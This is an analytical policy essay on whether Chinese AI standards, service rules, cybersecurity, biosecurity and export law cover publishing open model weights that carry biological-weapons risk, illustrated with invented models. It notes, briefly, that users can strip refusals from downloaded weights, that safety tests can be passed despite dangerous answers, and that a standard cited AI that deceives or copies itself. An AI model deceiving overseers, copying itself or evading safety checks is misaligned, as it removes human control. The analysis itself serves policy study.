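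Version 1.0 mentions open source by name only as one way to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. It cites the risk that "certain countries" would use export restrictions to cut China off from chips, software and tools. To make the supply chain more secure, it recommends making AI technologies public under open-source terms, developing chips and software jointly, and diversifying suppliers.

The framework also has an entry on the theft of a model's parameters. It lists harms to intellectual property, business secrets and the model's reliability, but not the harm a dangerous model could do outside its developer's control. The entry hardly applies to a company that publishes its weights, since the company has chosen to make them public.

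Version 2.0 has much more on the subject. According to Jiang, its preface lists the release of capable "lightweight" models as one reason an update was needed, because open-sourcing them had made AI much easier to deploy. These small models also matter for misuse because a criminal can run and modify one at home.

Sheehan and Singer describe the framework as containing the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They find two such risks in it. The first is an older concern, that models inherit flaws from the model they are built on. The framework now explicitly includes open-source models in this concern and adds that defects can grow as well as spread when many developers build on the same base. The second risk is new to the framework, which warns that open-source foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

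Inherited flaws and malicious models have different victims and need different solutions. An inherited flaw puts users of downstream models at risk, and the original developer, the downstream companies and the users all want it fixed. With a malicious model, the person who downloads the weights causes the harm, and better information about faults will not stop that person and may even help.

Biological misuse fits the framework's entry on malicious models, because someone could take Model A, train away its refusals and perhaps add material on dangerous pathogens. But that entry is about criminals, and the framework mentions extremists and terrorists only in the weapons entry. The passages Sheehan and Singer quote don't connect the two entries, even though a terrorist with downloaded weights would fit both.

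By 2026 open source had also become a supply-chain worry. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology centre, told state media that China still needed routine professional testing of open-source components for back doors, which are hidden ways into a system that someone has planted on purpose, 央广网 reports. Open components were supposed to make China less dependent on foreign companies, but they can carry hidden dangers that Chinese users have to check for.

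The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese companies promote open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect them, modify them and use them for defence. This is a good argument about back doors and other flaws, but inspection would not remove a model's skill at virology.

### Where the countermeasures act

The Framework's core pairs risks with measures to address them. Some measures apply to the model before anyone downloads it, while others depend on a company that still runs the model and can see how customers use it.

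| Measure | Version | Risk it addresses | Stage | Effect once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sensitive weapons data out of training | 1.0 and 2.0 | Bad or leaked data in 1.0; weapons in 2.0 | Training data | Lasts, but only partly effective |
| Limit services to a preset scope and cut features open to abuse | 1.0 | Weapons and crime | Model behaviour and use | Little, unless the developer removes the ability itself |
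| Trace the end use of AI systems | 1.0 | Weapons and crime | Use | Almost none |
| Protect the model from tampering in operation | 1.0 | Inherited flaws, among others | Use | None for copies that others run |
| Assess more carefully how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models | 2.0 | Open-source risks | Before release or reuse | Useful for flaws |
| Comply with export controls when providing models abroad | 1.0 | Data risks | Release | Depends on what export law covers |

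Excluding weapons data is the most durable of these measures, but the table at the end of version 1.0 lists it under improper training data and data leakage, not under weapons risk. For weapons risk, the table lists only two measures, limiting services and tracing end use. Both assume that a provider stands between the model and its user, but there may be no such provider when a developer publishes the weights.

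Version 2.0 at least partly corrected this. Sheehan and Singer list data exclusion among its measures against weapons misuse, in nearly the same words as before. But the new explanation of the risk shows the measure's limits. If some of the danger comes from retrieval, a model can find in outside documents what its developer left out of its training data. If the weights are open, anyone can attach a retrieval tool, and no provider can turn it off.

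The word "sensitive" is also hard to apply, because the drafters say the worrying material includes basic scientific theory, much of which appears in ordinary textbooks. A developer can probably remove detailed weapons documents without much loss, but removing all the underlying biology would leave a model of little use to a medical student. Version 1.0 has no list of pathogens, topics or types of data that would show where to stop.

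Model C's training data included viral sequences. If sequences from dangerous viruses count as sensitive data in the field of biological weapons, the developer went against the Framework during training, but if public genetic data is not sensitive, it did not. In either case, the advice covers how to build the model, not what to do with one that has already learned from the data.

Version 2.0's measure against open-source risks only recommends assessing more carefully how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call it unsatisfying. The measure addresses inherited flaws but offers almost no protection against someone who deliberately trains a malicious model, because the harmful behavior is then intended, not a flaw that an assessor could find and report.

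Version 2.0 has over 30 other technical measures across a system's life, by Geopolitechs' count. They include kill switches, logs, watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI output) and the ability to restore an earlier version. Most would work well for a hosted chatbot, but people who run their own copies of a model can remove or ignore them. Geopolitechs also lists open-source and supply-chain security among the governance measures, which is a reasonable aim but not a rule about release.

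### Biology and the decision to publish

No passage in version 1.0 advises developers to withhold or delay the release of model weights because of weapons risk, though several come close in different ways.

Under the AI Safety Governance Framework, those who provide models and algorithms abroad should comply with export controls. This could in principle stop a release of open weights, because publishing them on a site that foreigners can use might count as providing a model abroad. But the provision only refers to other law, so it would restrict large models or biologically dangerous ones only if export law already did.

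The framework also proposes that the government register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass an unspecified threshold, or that serve particular sectors. The threshold would probably cover Model B first and might cover Model A, but Model C would not need to be registered unless the authorities chose biology as one of the sectors. Registration would not in itself prevent a system's release. The proposal calls for registered systems to have adequate protection throughout their life cycles, but doesn't mention whether their owners may publish the weights.

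The framework's guidelines for developers come closest to addressing the decision to release a model. Under them, developers should test their models regularly, write detailed reports and propose improvements. They should also judge whether a product is ready according to the legal and risk management requirements of its target market. However, the guidelines don't specify any biological test or any result that should stop a release. A careful company could take them as a reason to test Model A's virology skills and hold the model back if the results were alarming. Another company could test only for offensive content and factual errors, publish the weights and reasonably claim to have followed the same guidelines.

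Version 2.0 also seems to lack any advice to keep the weights of biologically capable models private. Sheehan and Singer examined its treatment of open models closely, quoted its countermeasure and found it disappointing. Such advice would have been the most striking item in the document for them, and it is hard to believe that they missed it. The drafters had already written that models contain weapons knowledge, that terrorists might use it, and that open weights make malicious models easier to train, but they stopped short of concluding that some weights should stay private.

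There are a few possible reasons. Standards officials may have thought they lacked the authority to contradict a State Council policy in favour of open source, issued less than three weeks earlier. Contributors such as Alibaba had little reason to ask for such advice. Or the drafters may have thought that current models were not yet dangerous enough to warrant it. More broadly, Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice, and hopes that standards and testing will let it avoid heavier rules.

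### Grading Models A and C

A risk-grading system could have filled this gap without mentioning open source, if it had put models with certain biological abilities in its top grade and called for developers to keep the weights of all top-grade models private.

Version 1.0 included only the general idea of classifying AI systems by their features and uses. Version 2.0 has a scheme based on three factors: the nature of the application, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. Assessors are supposed to use these factors to assign one of five grades. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

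Sheehan and Singer find the scheme high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and report that the drafters wanted each sector's regulators to adapt it. ISACA's *Navigating Global AI Governance* contrasts it with the EU's AI Act, whose four categories include one for prohibited systems. The Act is a law, so that prohibition is legally binding. A Chinese developer whose model was rated "extremely serious" would have no new legal duty as a result.

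An assessor who applied the three factors to the invented releases might reason as follows.

| Factor | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the application | Almost anything; the user decides | Biological research, such as drug design |
| Level of intelligence | High, though outside the global top ten | Low by general tests; highly specialised |
| Scale of use | Potentially very large | Probably small, mostly researchers |
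| Plausible grade | Considerable or major | Anywhere from low to major |

Model A would get a fairly high grade, mostly because it is a capable general model that many people could use for many things. A model of the same size that knew no virology would score about the same, unless the assessor tested for virology and counted the result under "intelligence" or "application".

Model C is harder to grade. It looks harmless on two of the three factors, because it cannot hold a conversation and few people would know how to use it, so its grade depends on the third factor, its application. An assessor who thinks of the application as drug research might give it a low or moderate grade, while one who considers that the same model could help to design a virus would give it a much higher one. The second assessor has the better case, but the three factors alone provide no basis for choosing between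 the two grades.

Scale of use is a poor guide to weapons risk, because one competent group is enough for a biological weapon. It makes more sense as a measure for job losses or false information, where more users generally mean more harm. A developer also learns how many people use a model only after releasing it, and if the weights have been published, it is then too late to act on the grade.

A regulator could fix much of this when adapting the scheme. For example, health or science officials could put any model trained on data about dangerous viruses in the top grade, no matter how few people use it. They would still need a binding rule that sets consequences for that grade.

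### TC260 standards on open models and severe risks

TC260 influences companies more through its technical standards, which binding rules can incorporate, than through the Framework. In 2025 it began turning the Framework into standards, starting with familiar harms.

Sheehan and Singer report that in January 2025, four months after version 1.0, the committee released a draft "AI Safety Standards System" outlining the standards it would need to put the Framework into practice. China's standards plans from early that year also mentioned frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The term covers severe dangers from the most advanced models, such as weapons misuse and loss of human control. Plans of this kind set priorities for standards writers but don't yet give developers any requirements to follow.

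The standards that followed were more conventional. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the final versions of China's first national AI security standards kept the earlier drafts' focus on current harms rather than frontier risks. One of them sets security requirements for generative AI services. The labelling standards, also now in force, help people recognise AI-generated content, including fakes, but do not affect who can download a model.

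On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 came out, TC260 published a practice guide on emergency response. It explains how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that it does not explicitly address frontier risks. The guide is final, but it has no more legal force than the Framework. Emergency response also comes too late for open weights, because a developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

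The most relevant project is a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. TC260 invited organisations to help draft it ten days after version 2.0 appeared, and SESEC describes it as one of several standards expected to follow from the new grading principles. Models A and C are files that other people will turn into applications, so if the drafters grade only finished applications, a developer could publish either model before the standard applied.

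None of these standards is specifically about open-weight models. Progress on testing them also seems slow. Version 2.0 called for better assessment of flaws in open-source models, and a year later Wang still listed back doors in open-source components among the gaps, along with polluted training data and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrails are the refusals and filters that stop a model from giving dangerous answers, so tests of them could well include questions about biological weapons. But a good result would be only mildly reassuring for an open-weight model, because users can remove its guardrails.

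Version 3.0 may define a clearer role for such tests. Li Yangchun, of the state institute that helped draft it, told 央广网 about a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. The report also describes companies building safety into every step from design to withdrawal. That system could catch a model like A or C before its developer published the weights if testers removed the model's safeguards and measured its biological abilities. TC260 would have to write that test into a standard, and a regulator would have to decide what happens to a model that fails.

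## Rules on public AI services and whether they cover weight release

China requires companies to assess the safety of many public AI services and file the results with the government. The regulation that requires this is binding, unlike TC260's Framework. But it applies to services, and a developer that only posts weights for download does not seem to be providing one. The accompanying safety test also has no category for biological weapons, so a model can pass without anyone checking its answers about viruses.

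### Whom the Interim Measures bind

Seven central agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content (Article 2). Selling access through an API counts as providing a service (Article 22).

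Article 2 also excludes from the Measures any company, university or other body that researches, develops or uses generative AI but has not offered a generative AI service to the mainland public. A comparison by the Chinese law firm Han Kun shows that the April 2023 draft had no such exclusion and applied to "developing and using" generative AI products to serve the public, where the final text has only "using". Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the same firm, thought the exclusion would greatly reduce the compliance burden on companies still developing a model. The exclusion also reassured companies that wanted to use AI only internally.

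The definitions in Article 22 suggest that releasing weights is also outside the Measures. Generative AI "technology" means models and related techniques that can generate content, while a "provider" is someone who uses that technology to provide a service. Weights are technology in this sense, but they generate content only when someone runs them, and that person may have no connection to the developer.

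Article 22 covers services provided through APIs "and other means", and a regulator could call a public download one of those means. However, the duties this would impose make little sense for a download, because a developer cannot carry them out for a copy on someone else's computer. Providers must sign agreements with registered users, keep users' inputs confidential, label generated images and video, and keep the service stable. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter. If they find a user doing something illegal, they must warn the user or restrict the account, keep the records and report that as well.

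So the Measures are better read as not covering weight release by itself. But no article mentions weights or open source, and the regulator could read the Measures differently.

The duty to act against illegal use matters for biological misuse because a hosted chatbot's provider must intervene if it discovers that a customer is trying to make a weapon, regardless of the chatbot's test scores. This protection does not extend to privately run copies of a model.

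### The assessment and the filing

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only from public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means those that could influence what many people think or do. A general chatbot easily qualifies, but a specialised tool for chemists might not.

The filing system predates the Measures. Sheehan traces it to the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the authorities wrote out of concern about how algorithms spread news. Developers submit a security self-assessment and information about how they trained and deployed an algorithm, including the datasets. The public can see only a limited version of the filing.

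A provider that violates the Measures faces penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws have no applicable provision, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. These sanctions all apply to the provider and its service, and none requires a developer to take down published weights.

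The Measures don't specify what the assessment should contain, but TC260 did so in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It allows a company to test its own service or hire an outside assessor. If the company tests its own service, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign the report. A company that fails some requirements can explain why and describe its plan for meeting them, and the report's conclusion is then that the service partially meets the requirements.

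The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is only recommended, but its introduction describes it as supporting the filing process, so a company that disregarded it would need another way to convince the regulator that its service was safe. In the introduction to its translation, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies compete and update their models.

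### What the test measures

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their health, privacy and reputation
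- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical information

The assessment covers both the training data and the model's answers, with the same main thresholds in both documents.

| What the assessor checks | Size of the question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | None | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
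| The training data as a whole | None | 4,000 items by hand; 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand; 98% by software |
| The model's answers | At least 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand; 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, on values and discrimination | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

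The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords. It updates this list every week and the question banks every month. The last row of the table is there because a chatbot that refused to discuss Chinese politics at all would otherwise get an excellent score.

A test like this estimates reasonably well how often a model produces common kinds of unwanted content, but it is poor at finding rare and very dangerous content. If one item in a million in Model A's training data were a detailed document about making a weapon, a hand check of 4,000 random items would have about a 0.4% chance of finding one. The software check covers far more data, but its keywords and classifiers are built to find the listed risks.

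The pass mark for answers has a similar weakness. A company could add 20 questions on biological weapons to a bank of 2,000, and about ten would appear in a random sample of 1,000. If the model gave dangerous answers to all ten and acceptable answers to the rest, it would score 99%, above the required 90%. A single useful answer could be enough to help someone make a weapon, so an average is less suitable here than for offensive remarks, which each do limited harm.

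### Where weapons appear, and where they do not

Under the general provisions of TC260-003, providers had to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to the possible use of generative AI to write malware or "create biological or chemical weapons". But that passage is in chapter 4, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so providers did not have to test for the weapons risk or report on it.

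The 2025 standard dropped the passage, so the test most closely tied to the filing system now contains less about biological weapons than it did in 2024. The standard's issuers may have thought the passage did not belong in a document with measurable requirements, or they may have preferred to leave such risks to the Framework, whose second version covered them at greater length a few months later.

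Some of the 31 risks come close to covering weapons instructions. The promotion of terrorism or extremism might not cover instructions for growing a pathogen, which can be neutral in tone and promote nothing. "Endangering national security" and endangering another person's physical health are broader, and an assessor could classify weapons instructions under either. A catch-all category for other content prohibited by laws and regulations covers weapons instructions only if some other law prohibits them.

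A conscientious company could therefore test for biological misuse under these headings. The minimum numbers of questions per risk add up to 1,130 of the required 2,000, and the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes. But it could use all 870 on separatism and pornography and still comply.

The rule on refusals may even discourage caution. Under both documents, a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and should answer all others. A question about why a virus is not growing in a particular cell culture fits neither description. Ordinary virologists ask such practical questions, but a strong model's answers could also help a weapons maker. A developer that trained its model to refuse them would be going beyond what the standard requires, and arguably against it.

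### Building a service on someone else's model

TC260-003 required companies that built a service on another developer's model to use a foundation model already filed with the authorities. This gave developers a commercial reason to file, because Chinese companies could not properly use unfiled models for public services. The rule did not prevent anyone from publishing an unfiled model, and it did not affect users abroad.

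The 2025 standard does not contain this rule. The Interim Measures still require providers to use foundation models with "lawful sources", but that phrase seems to refer to a model's origin, not its safety. Regulators may continue to ask for a filed model in practice.

The rest of the standard mostly covers the finished service. The provider has to publish a summary of the models it uses, test their answers, check regularly for back doors and audit open-source frameworks for security flaws. It also has to check the training data, which is difficult if another company trained the model and kept the data secret. The standard has no special procedure for this. The provider can document the data it used for its own fine-tuning, but it has little information about the trillions of tokens used in the original training.

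The standard has a section on models that run on the user's own device, such as an assistant built into a phone. Users must activate these services through official channels, and the software must include a module that filters the model's output, keeps logs and downloads new keyword lists when the device is online. So the drafters considered models outside a company's data centre, but assumed the company would still control the software around the model. Open weights come without such a module, or with one the user can delete. If regulators applied this section to ordinary weight releases, hardly any developer could comply.

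### Who owes what after a release

Suppose a developer in China posts a model's weights but runs no service. Months later, a second company downloads them and opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. The Interim Measures would divide responsibilities roughly as follows.

| Who | Duties under the Interim Measures |
|---|---|
| The developer that posted the weights | Probably none |
| The second company | All the duties of a provider, plus assessment and filing if the service could influence public opinion |
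| A company or university in China that uses the model only internally | None |
| A company abroad that serves only users abroad | None |
| A company abroad that serves users in mainland China | Must follow the Measures; Chinese authorities can take technical steps against the service |

Article 9 makes the second company responsible for what its chatbot generates, as if it had produced the content itself. If the company finds that the model gives dangerous answers, it must retrain its own copy and report the problem. The developer's original file stays online, and the Measures do not require either company to warn others who have downloaded it.

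This arrangement works well for censorship because the authorities mostly want to control what large numbers of people in China see, and a model can reach them only as a service. But a group that wants a weapon can use a private copy, possibly in another country, and the Measures then apply to neither the group nor the developer.

The result for the three invented releases is almost the same in each case.

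| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting the weights | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| A second company's public service in China | Covered, and would very likely need filing | Covered, and would very likely need filing | Possibly covered, but unlikely to need filing |
| Would the required test reveal dangerous biological skill? | No | No | No |

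Models A and B would take the same test. Model A's strength in virology would not count against it, and might help slightly if an assessor asked medical questions and graded the answers for accuracy.

Model C fits the rules badly even as a service. A protein or DNA sequence could count as "other content" under Article 2, but it is hard to see how a tool that produces sequences could mobilise society. If its provider did file, the assessor would have to test the model on subversion, discrimination and Chinese history, although it can't hold a conversation. The assessor would also check its training data for content such as separatism, pornography and insults. Viral genomes contain none of these, so data on even the most dangerous viruses would probably pass with nothing flagged.

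### Developers that also run a service

This gap may be smaller in practice, because most large Chinese developers of open models also run a chatbot or an API in China. That makes them providers, so they have to file the service. The model they publish is often the one they have tested, or a close variant of it. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were among the organisations that drafted GB/T 45654-2025.

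The design of the test strengthens this argument. Assessors judge what the model itself produces, before any separate filter is applied, so a developer cannot pass just by adding a keyword filter to a model that has not been trained to comply. Much of the required behaviour has to be in the weights, so a rule about services in China has also changed the models that people download worldwide. Webster (2026) likewise observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights at release.

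The argument is fairly convincing for political content but much weaker for biology, because passing the test shows very little about a model's ability to help with a weapon. Users can also remove any refusals, and neither the Measures nor the standard requires a developer to wait for its filing before posting the weights. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an important update, but this requirement concerns the service, and a developer could publish a version that it never offers as a service.

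The argument also does not apply to developers that do not run a service. A university laboratory that publishes a model like Model C may have no chatbot, no filing and no regular contact with the internet regulator.

The government has informal power over companies with filed services. A company that needs the regulator's cooperation for its main product would probably listen if an official asked it not to publish a model. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop releases by legal or other means, so he concludes that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, three recent Chinese models, as an unacceptable risk. That is plausible, but officials can only object to a risk they have looked for, and the filing test would not have shown them a biological risk.

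### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The Interim Measures are based partly on the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature's Standing Committee amended in October 2025. The amendments took effect on 1 January 2026 and added the law's first article on AI. Under Article 20 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the state supports AI research, training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. The article gives developers no duties.

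Other changes have more practical effect. According to the Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan where the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum is now 10 million yuan. The law also now covers any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, not only attacks on critical infrastructure. Someone abroad who used a Chinese open model to attack Chinese networks could therefore face sanctions, but the developer would have no new duty before publishing the model.

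The law's ban on publishing dangerous tools, in Article 29, covers only programs and tools specifically meant for computer attacks, such as breaking into networks or stealing data. A model trained purely for hacking might fall under this ban, whether the developer hosted it or posted the weights. A general model that happens to be good at hacking probably would not, because hacking is not its specific purpose. The article has no equivalent rule for biology, and Models A and C would be unaffected.

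Article 24 might apply to open weights if a regulator treated them as a "network product". The developer would then have to fix security defects, tell users about them and report them to the authorities, though a model's skill in virology is unlikely to count as such a defect. The developer would also have to follow the mandatory parts of national standards, but GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard.

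Article 20 may matter more for future rules. The internet regulator would need a basis in higher law to require an assessment before weights are released, and it could cite the article's wording on assessment and supervision. That wording may be too general to support a new duty.

### Proposals for a comprehensive AI law

China does not have a national AI law, which could directly settle whether weight release is covered. In October 2025, Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) described work on a single comprehensive AI law as stalled and the cybersecurity law amendments as part of a shift to a more flexible approach.

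Legal scholars have also written their own draft laws, most recently at Zhejiang University in October 2026, but these have no official standing. Scholars' drafts have tended to give open-source developers lighter duties or reduced liability, on the grounds that people who share their work for free should not bear the same burden as companies that sell a service. Such a provision would mostly write the present position on weight release into law. It could also make future restrictions harder, because a ministry could not override an exemption that the legislature had granted. A draft could avoid this by withholding the exemption from models with dangerous biological abilities, but someone would then have to define those abilities and test for them.

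The government has since returned to the idea of a comprehensive law. On 31 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up work on one, according to the technology news site IT Home. At the same press conference, commission spokesman Jiang Yi cited trillion-parameter open-source models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as signs of progress, and said that downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion worldwide. The commission seems unlikely to propose a broad limit on downloads, since it counts them as an achievement.

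The commission repeated the promise on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law, Caixin reports. Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical guidelines for its whole life cycle. Caixin's report gives no date for a draft and mentions neither open weights nor biology.

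The reference to the whole life cycle is the part most relevant to weight release, because a life cycle includes the stage between training a model and offering it as a service, a stage the Interim Measures leave out. If the new standards are mandatory and require an assessment before publication, they would apply to the developers of Models A and B even if neither ran a service. They would apply to Model C only if the drafters defined AI broadly enough to include a model that generates amino acid sequences. For any of the three, the assessment would help against biological misuse only if it covered biology, which the current one does not.

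## Whether biosecurity and weapons-export law reaches model weights

Two Chinese laws, the Biosecurity Law and the Export Control Law, deal directly with biological weapons and bind developers whether or not they run a public service. The Standing Committee of the legislature adopted both on 17 October 2020. Neither mentions AI models. The Biosecurity Law mainly regulates organisms, laboratories and genetic resources. The Export Control Law comes closer to covering model weights because its catch-all clause requires a licence even for unlisted items if the exporter knows, or should know, of certain dangerous uses. There is a reasonable argument that this clause covers posting some model weights online, but it depends on broad readings of "export" and "should know".

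### Organisms, laboratories and research

The Biosecurity Law took effect on 15 April 2021, and the legislature amended it in April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 2 of the amended law, available in translation as the National People's Congress' *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), covers activities concerning biosecurity, including those related to epidemics, biotechnology, pathogen laboratories, genetic resources, invasive species, drug resistance and defence against biological weapons. The last category is "other activities" related to biosecurity. Publishing a biological design model could fall into this category, but that would not by itself create a duty.

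The National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) defines "biological factors" as animals, plants, microorganisms, toxins and other active substances. It defines biological weapons as agents and toxins with no peaceful justification, along with the equipment for using them. None of the law's definitions mentions software or models.

The definition of biotechnology research is more flexible. It covers scientific work that involves "recognizing, transforming, synthesizing and using" organisms, and training a model on genomes is arguably a way of recognising how organisms work. On that reading, the developer of Model C does biotechnology research. Model A was trained mostly on text, so its developer almost certainly does not.

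Under Articles 35 to 38 of the Biosecurity Law, Model C's developer would then be responsible for the safety of its own research and would have to classify the project as low, medium or high risk. Only organisations established in China may do medium-risk or high-risk work, and they need a risk assessment as well as official approval or a filing. The law's penalties for ignoring the national safety norms range from 20,000 to 200,000 yuan.

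But these duties cover how people conduct research, not what they publish afterwards. A laboratory could classify its project correctly, assess the risks, and still post the model weights.

Article 34 is broader, since it prohibits biotechnology activities that may threaten public health. Fines for prohibited activities run from 1 million to 10 million yuan or more, and the people responsible can lose the right to work in the field for ten years or for life. A regulator could try to use this article to stop the release of Model C, but would have to treat uploading a file as biotechnology research or application.

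### The weapons ban and the treaty behind it

Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law prohibits anyone from developing, making, acquiring, storing or using biological weapons. It also prohibits helping others "in any way" to develop, make or acquire them. That wording is broad enough to cover giving a terrorist an AI model or access to one.

Assistance normally means helping a particular person, with at least some idea of what that person is doing, and a developer who publishes a model for everyone has no particular person in mind. The law does not define assistance, so a prosecutor could argue for a wider meaning, but that would be hard to do against a company that published a general model for ordinary commercial reasons. The chapter on penalties sets no specific fine for breaking Article 61 and leaves such cases to criminal law and other statutes.

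The ban reflects China's duties under the Biological Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1984. Member states promise never to develop or acquire biological weapons, transfer them to anyone, or help other states obtain them. They must also take the necessary measures to prevent such weapons on their own territory, though each state chooses its own measures. China could cite the convention as a reason to restrict a dangerous model, but the convention does not require a licence for software.

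The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are more directly relevant to the decision a research group has to make. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, completed them in 2021, and China has promoted them at meetings of the convention. They are ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Under one of them, scientists should weigh the benefits of spreading their findings against the possible harm. On a fair reading, a group with Model C should therefore think about viruses before it publishes. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a group that ignored them would face no penalty unless its employer had written them into its own rules.

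The Biosecurity Law could support firmer controls. Article 62 requires government departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment or technology that people could use for biological weapons or terrorism, and to supervise the listed items. This seems to provide the basis in higher law that a ministry would need to list biological design models. Article 18 provides more generally for lists of technologies, activities and "important biological resource data", and Article 20 provides for security reviews of major activities in biology.

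However, the law leaves most of this work to later documents. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* finds that the law's opening chapters direct officials to set up systems and draft standards without specifying what these should be, and give few details on enforcement. A power to list design models therefore does not restrict any release until a department uses it.

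### Genetic data and Model C's training set

The law might also limit the data Model C can be trained on. Its strictest data rules cover human genetic resources, which include physical samples, such as tissue and cells, and the information derived from them.

Article 56 of the Biosecurity Law requires organisations to get approval to store Chinese human genetic resources, use them in research with foreign partners or take them out of the country. Foreign organisations and the institutions they control may not collect or store them in China. Under Article 57, anyone who gives foreigners access to information about these resources must first report to the government department in charge and give it a copy of the information.

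If Model C's developer used human DNA as well as viral sequences, publishing the training data would require a report under Article 57. It is less clear whether publishing only the weights would. The definition includes data that "originated from" human material, which loosely describes weights, and a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. But the article is obviously aimed at the genetic record itself, not everything computed from it. The science ministry's 2023 implementing rules also exclude protein data, so a model trained on human proteins would probably fall outside the article.

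A duty to report is much weaker than a duty to get permission, and this one is meant to protect China's control over its population's genetic data. It might apply to a version of Model C trained on thousands of human genomes and no viruses, but it would not apply to one trained only on dangerous viruses.

The rules on pathogens mostly apply to physical samples. Laboratories that collect, store or transport highly dangerous microbes must meet special conditions and get approval for experiments. A developer who downloads viral genomes from a public database doesn't handle samples or do experiments in this sense. The government could classify particular pathogen data as a state secret or put it on a list under Article 18, but the Biosecurity Law itself sets no general limit on using published viral sequences to train a model.

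### Listed pathogens and listed technology

Export law starts from a list. The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) requires a licence for the export of listed items, which can be goods, technologies or services. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) applies this to dual-use items. It took effect on 1 December 2024 and replaced four older sets of rules, including one for biological products and equipment. (The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which has a pathogen entry of its own, is a separate instrument.)

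The commerce ministry's dual-use control list has several biological entries:

| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1C351 | Human and animal pathogens and toxins, from Ebola virus to botulinum toxin |
| 1C353 | Genetic material and modified organisms with sequences linked to the listed pathogens' ability to cause disease, or coding for listed toxins |
| 1C354 | Plant pathogens |
| 2B352 | Equipment for processing biological materials |
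| 1E301 | Technology for developing, producing or using the listed pathogens and genetic material |
| 2E301 | Technology for developing, producing or using the listed equipment |

According to its notes, the entry on genetic material covers chromosomes, genomes, plasmids and other physical carriers of DNA, so it does not cover Model C's training data. A text file containing the same DNA sequence is at most "technology".

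The technology entry is a stronger basis for covering model weights. The list defines technology as the specialised information and knowledge needed to develop, produce or use a product, and "development" includes design. If Model C can propose a modified version of a listed virus, its weights arguably contain information for designing one. The list also includes "models" among its examples of technical data, alongside blueprints, diagrams and formulas. However, those other examples suggest that the word refers to engineering models, and it would be odd for the drafters to bring in AI through one word in a definition.

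A stronger objection is that Model C is a general tool. Most of its training data may have nothing to do with listed pathogens, and its developer meant it for research. Microscopes and statistics software also help people study Ebola, but nobody would call them technology for developing it. The entry fits better if a developer has further trained a model like C on one family of listed viruses.

The list also treats software separately from technology. Its sections on materials and materials processing, which contain the biological entries, include programs for machine tools and for making composites, but none for biology. A different section includes software specially designed to model or simulate missiles, so the drafters knew how to control a design program.

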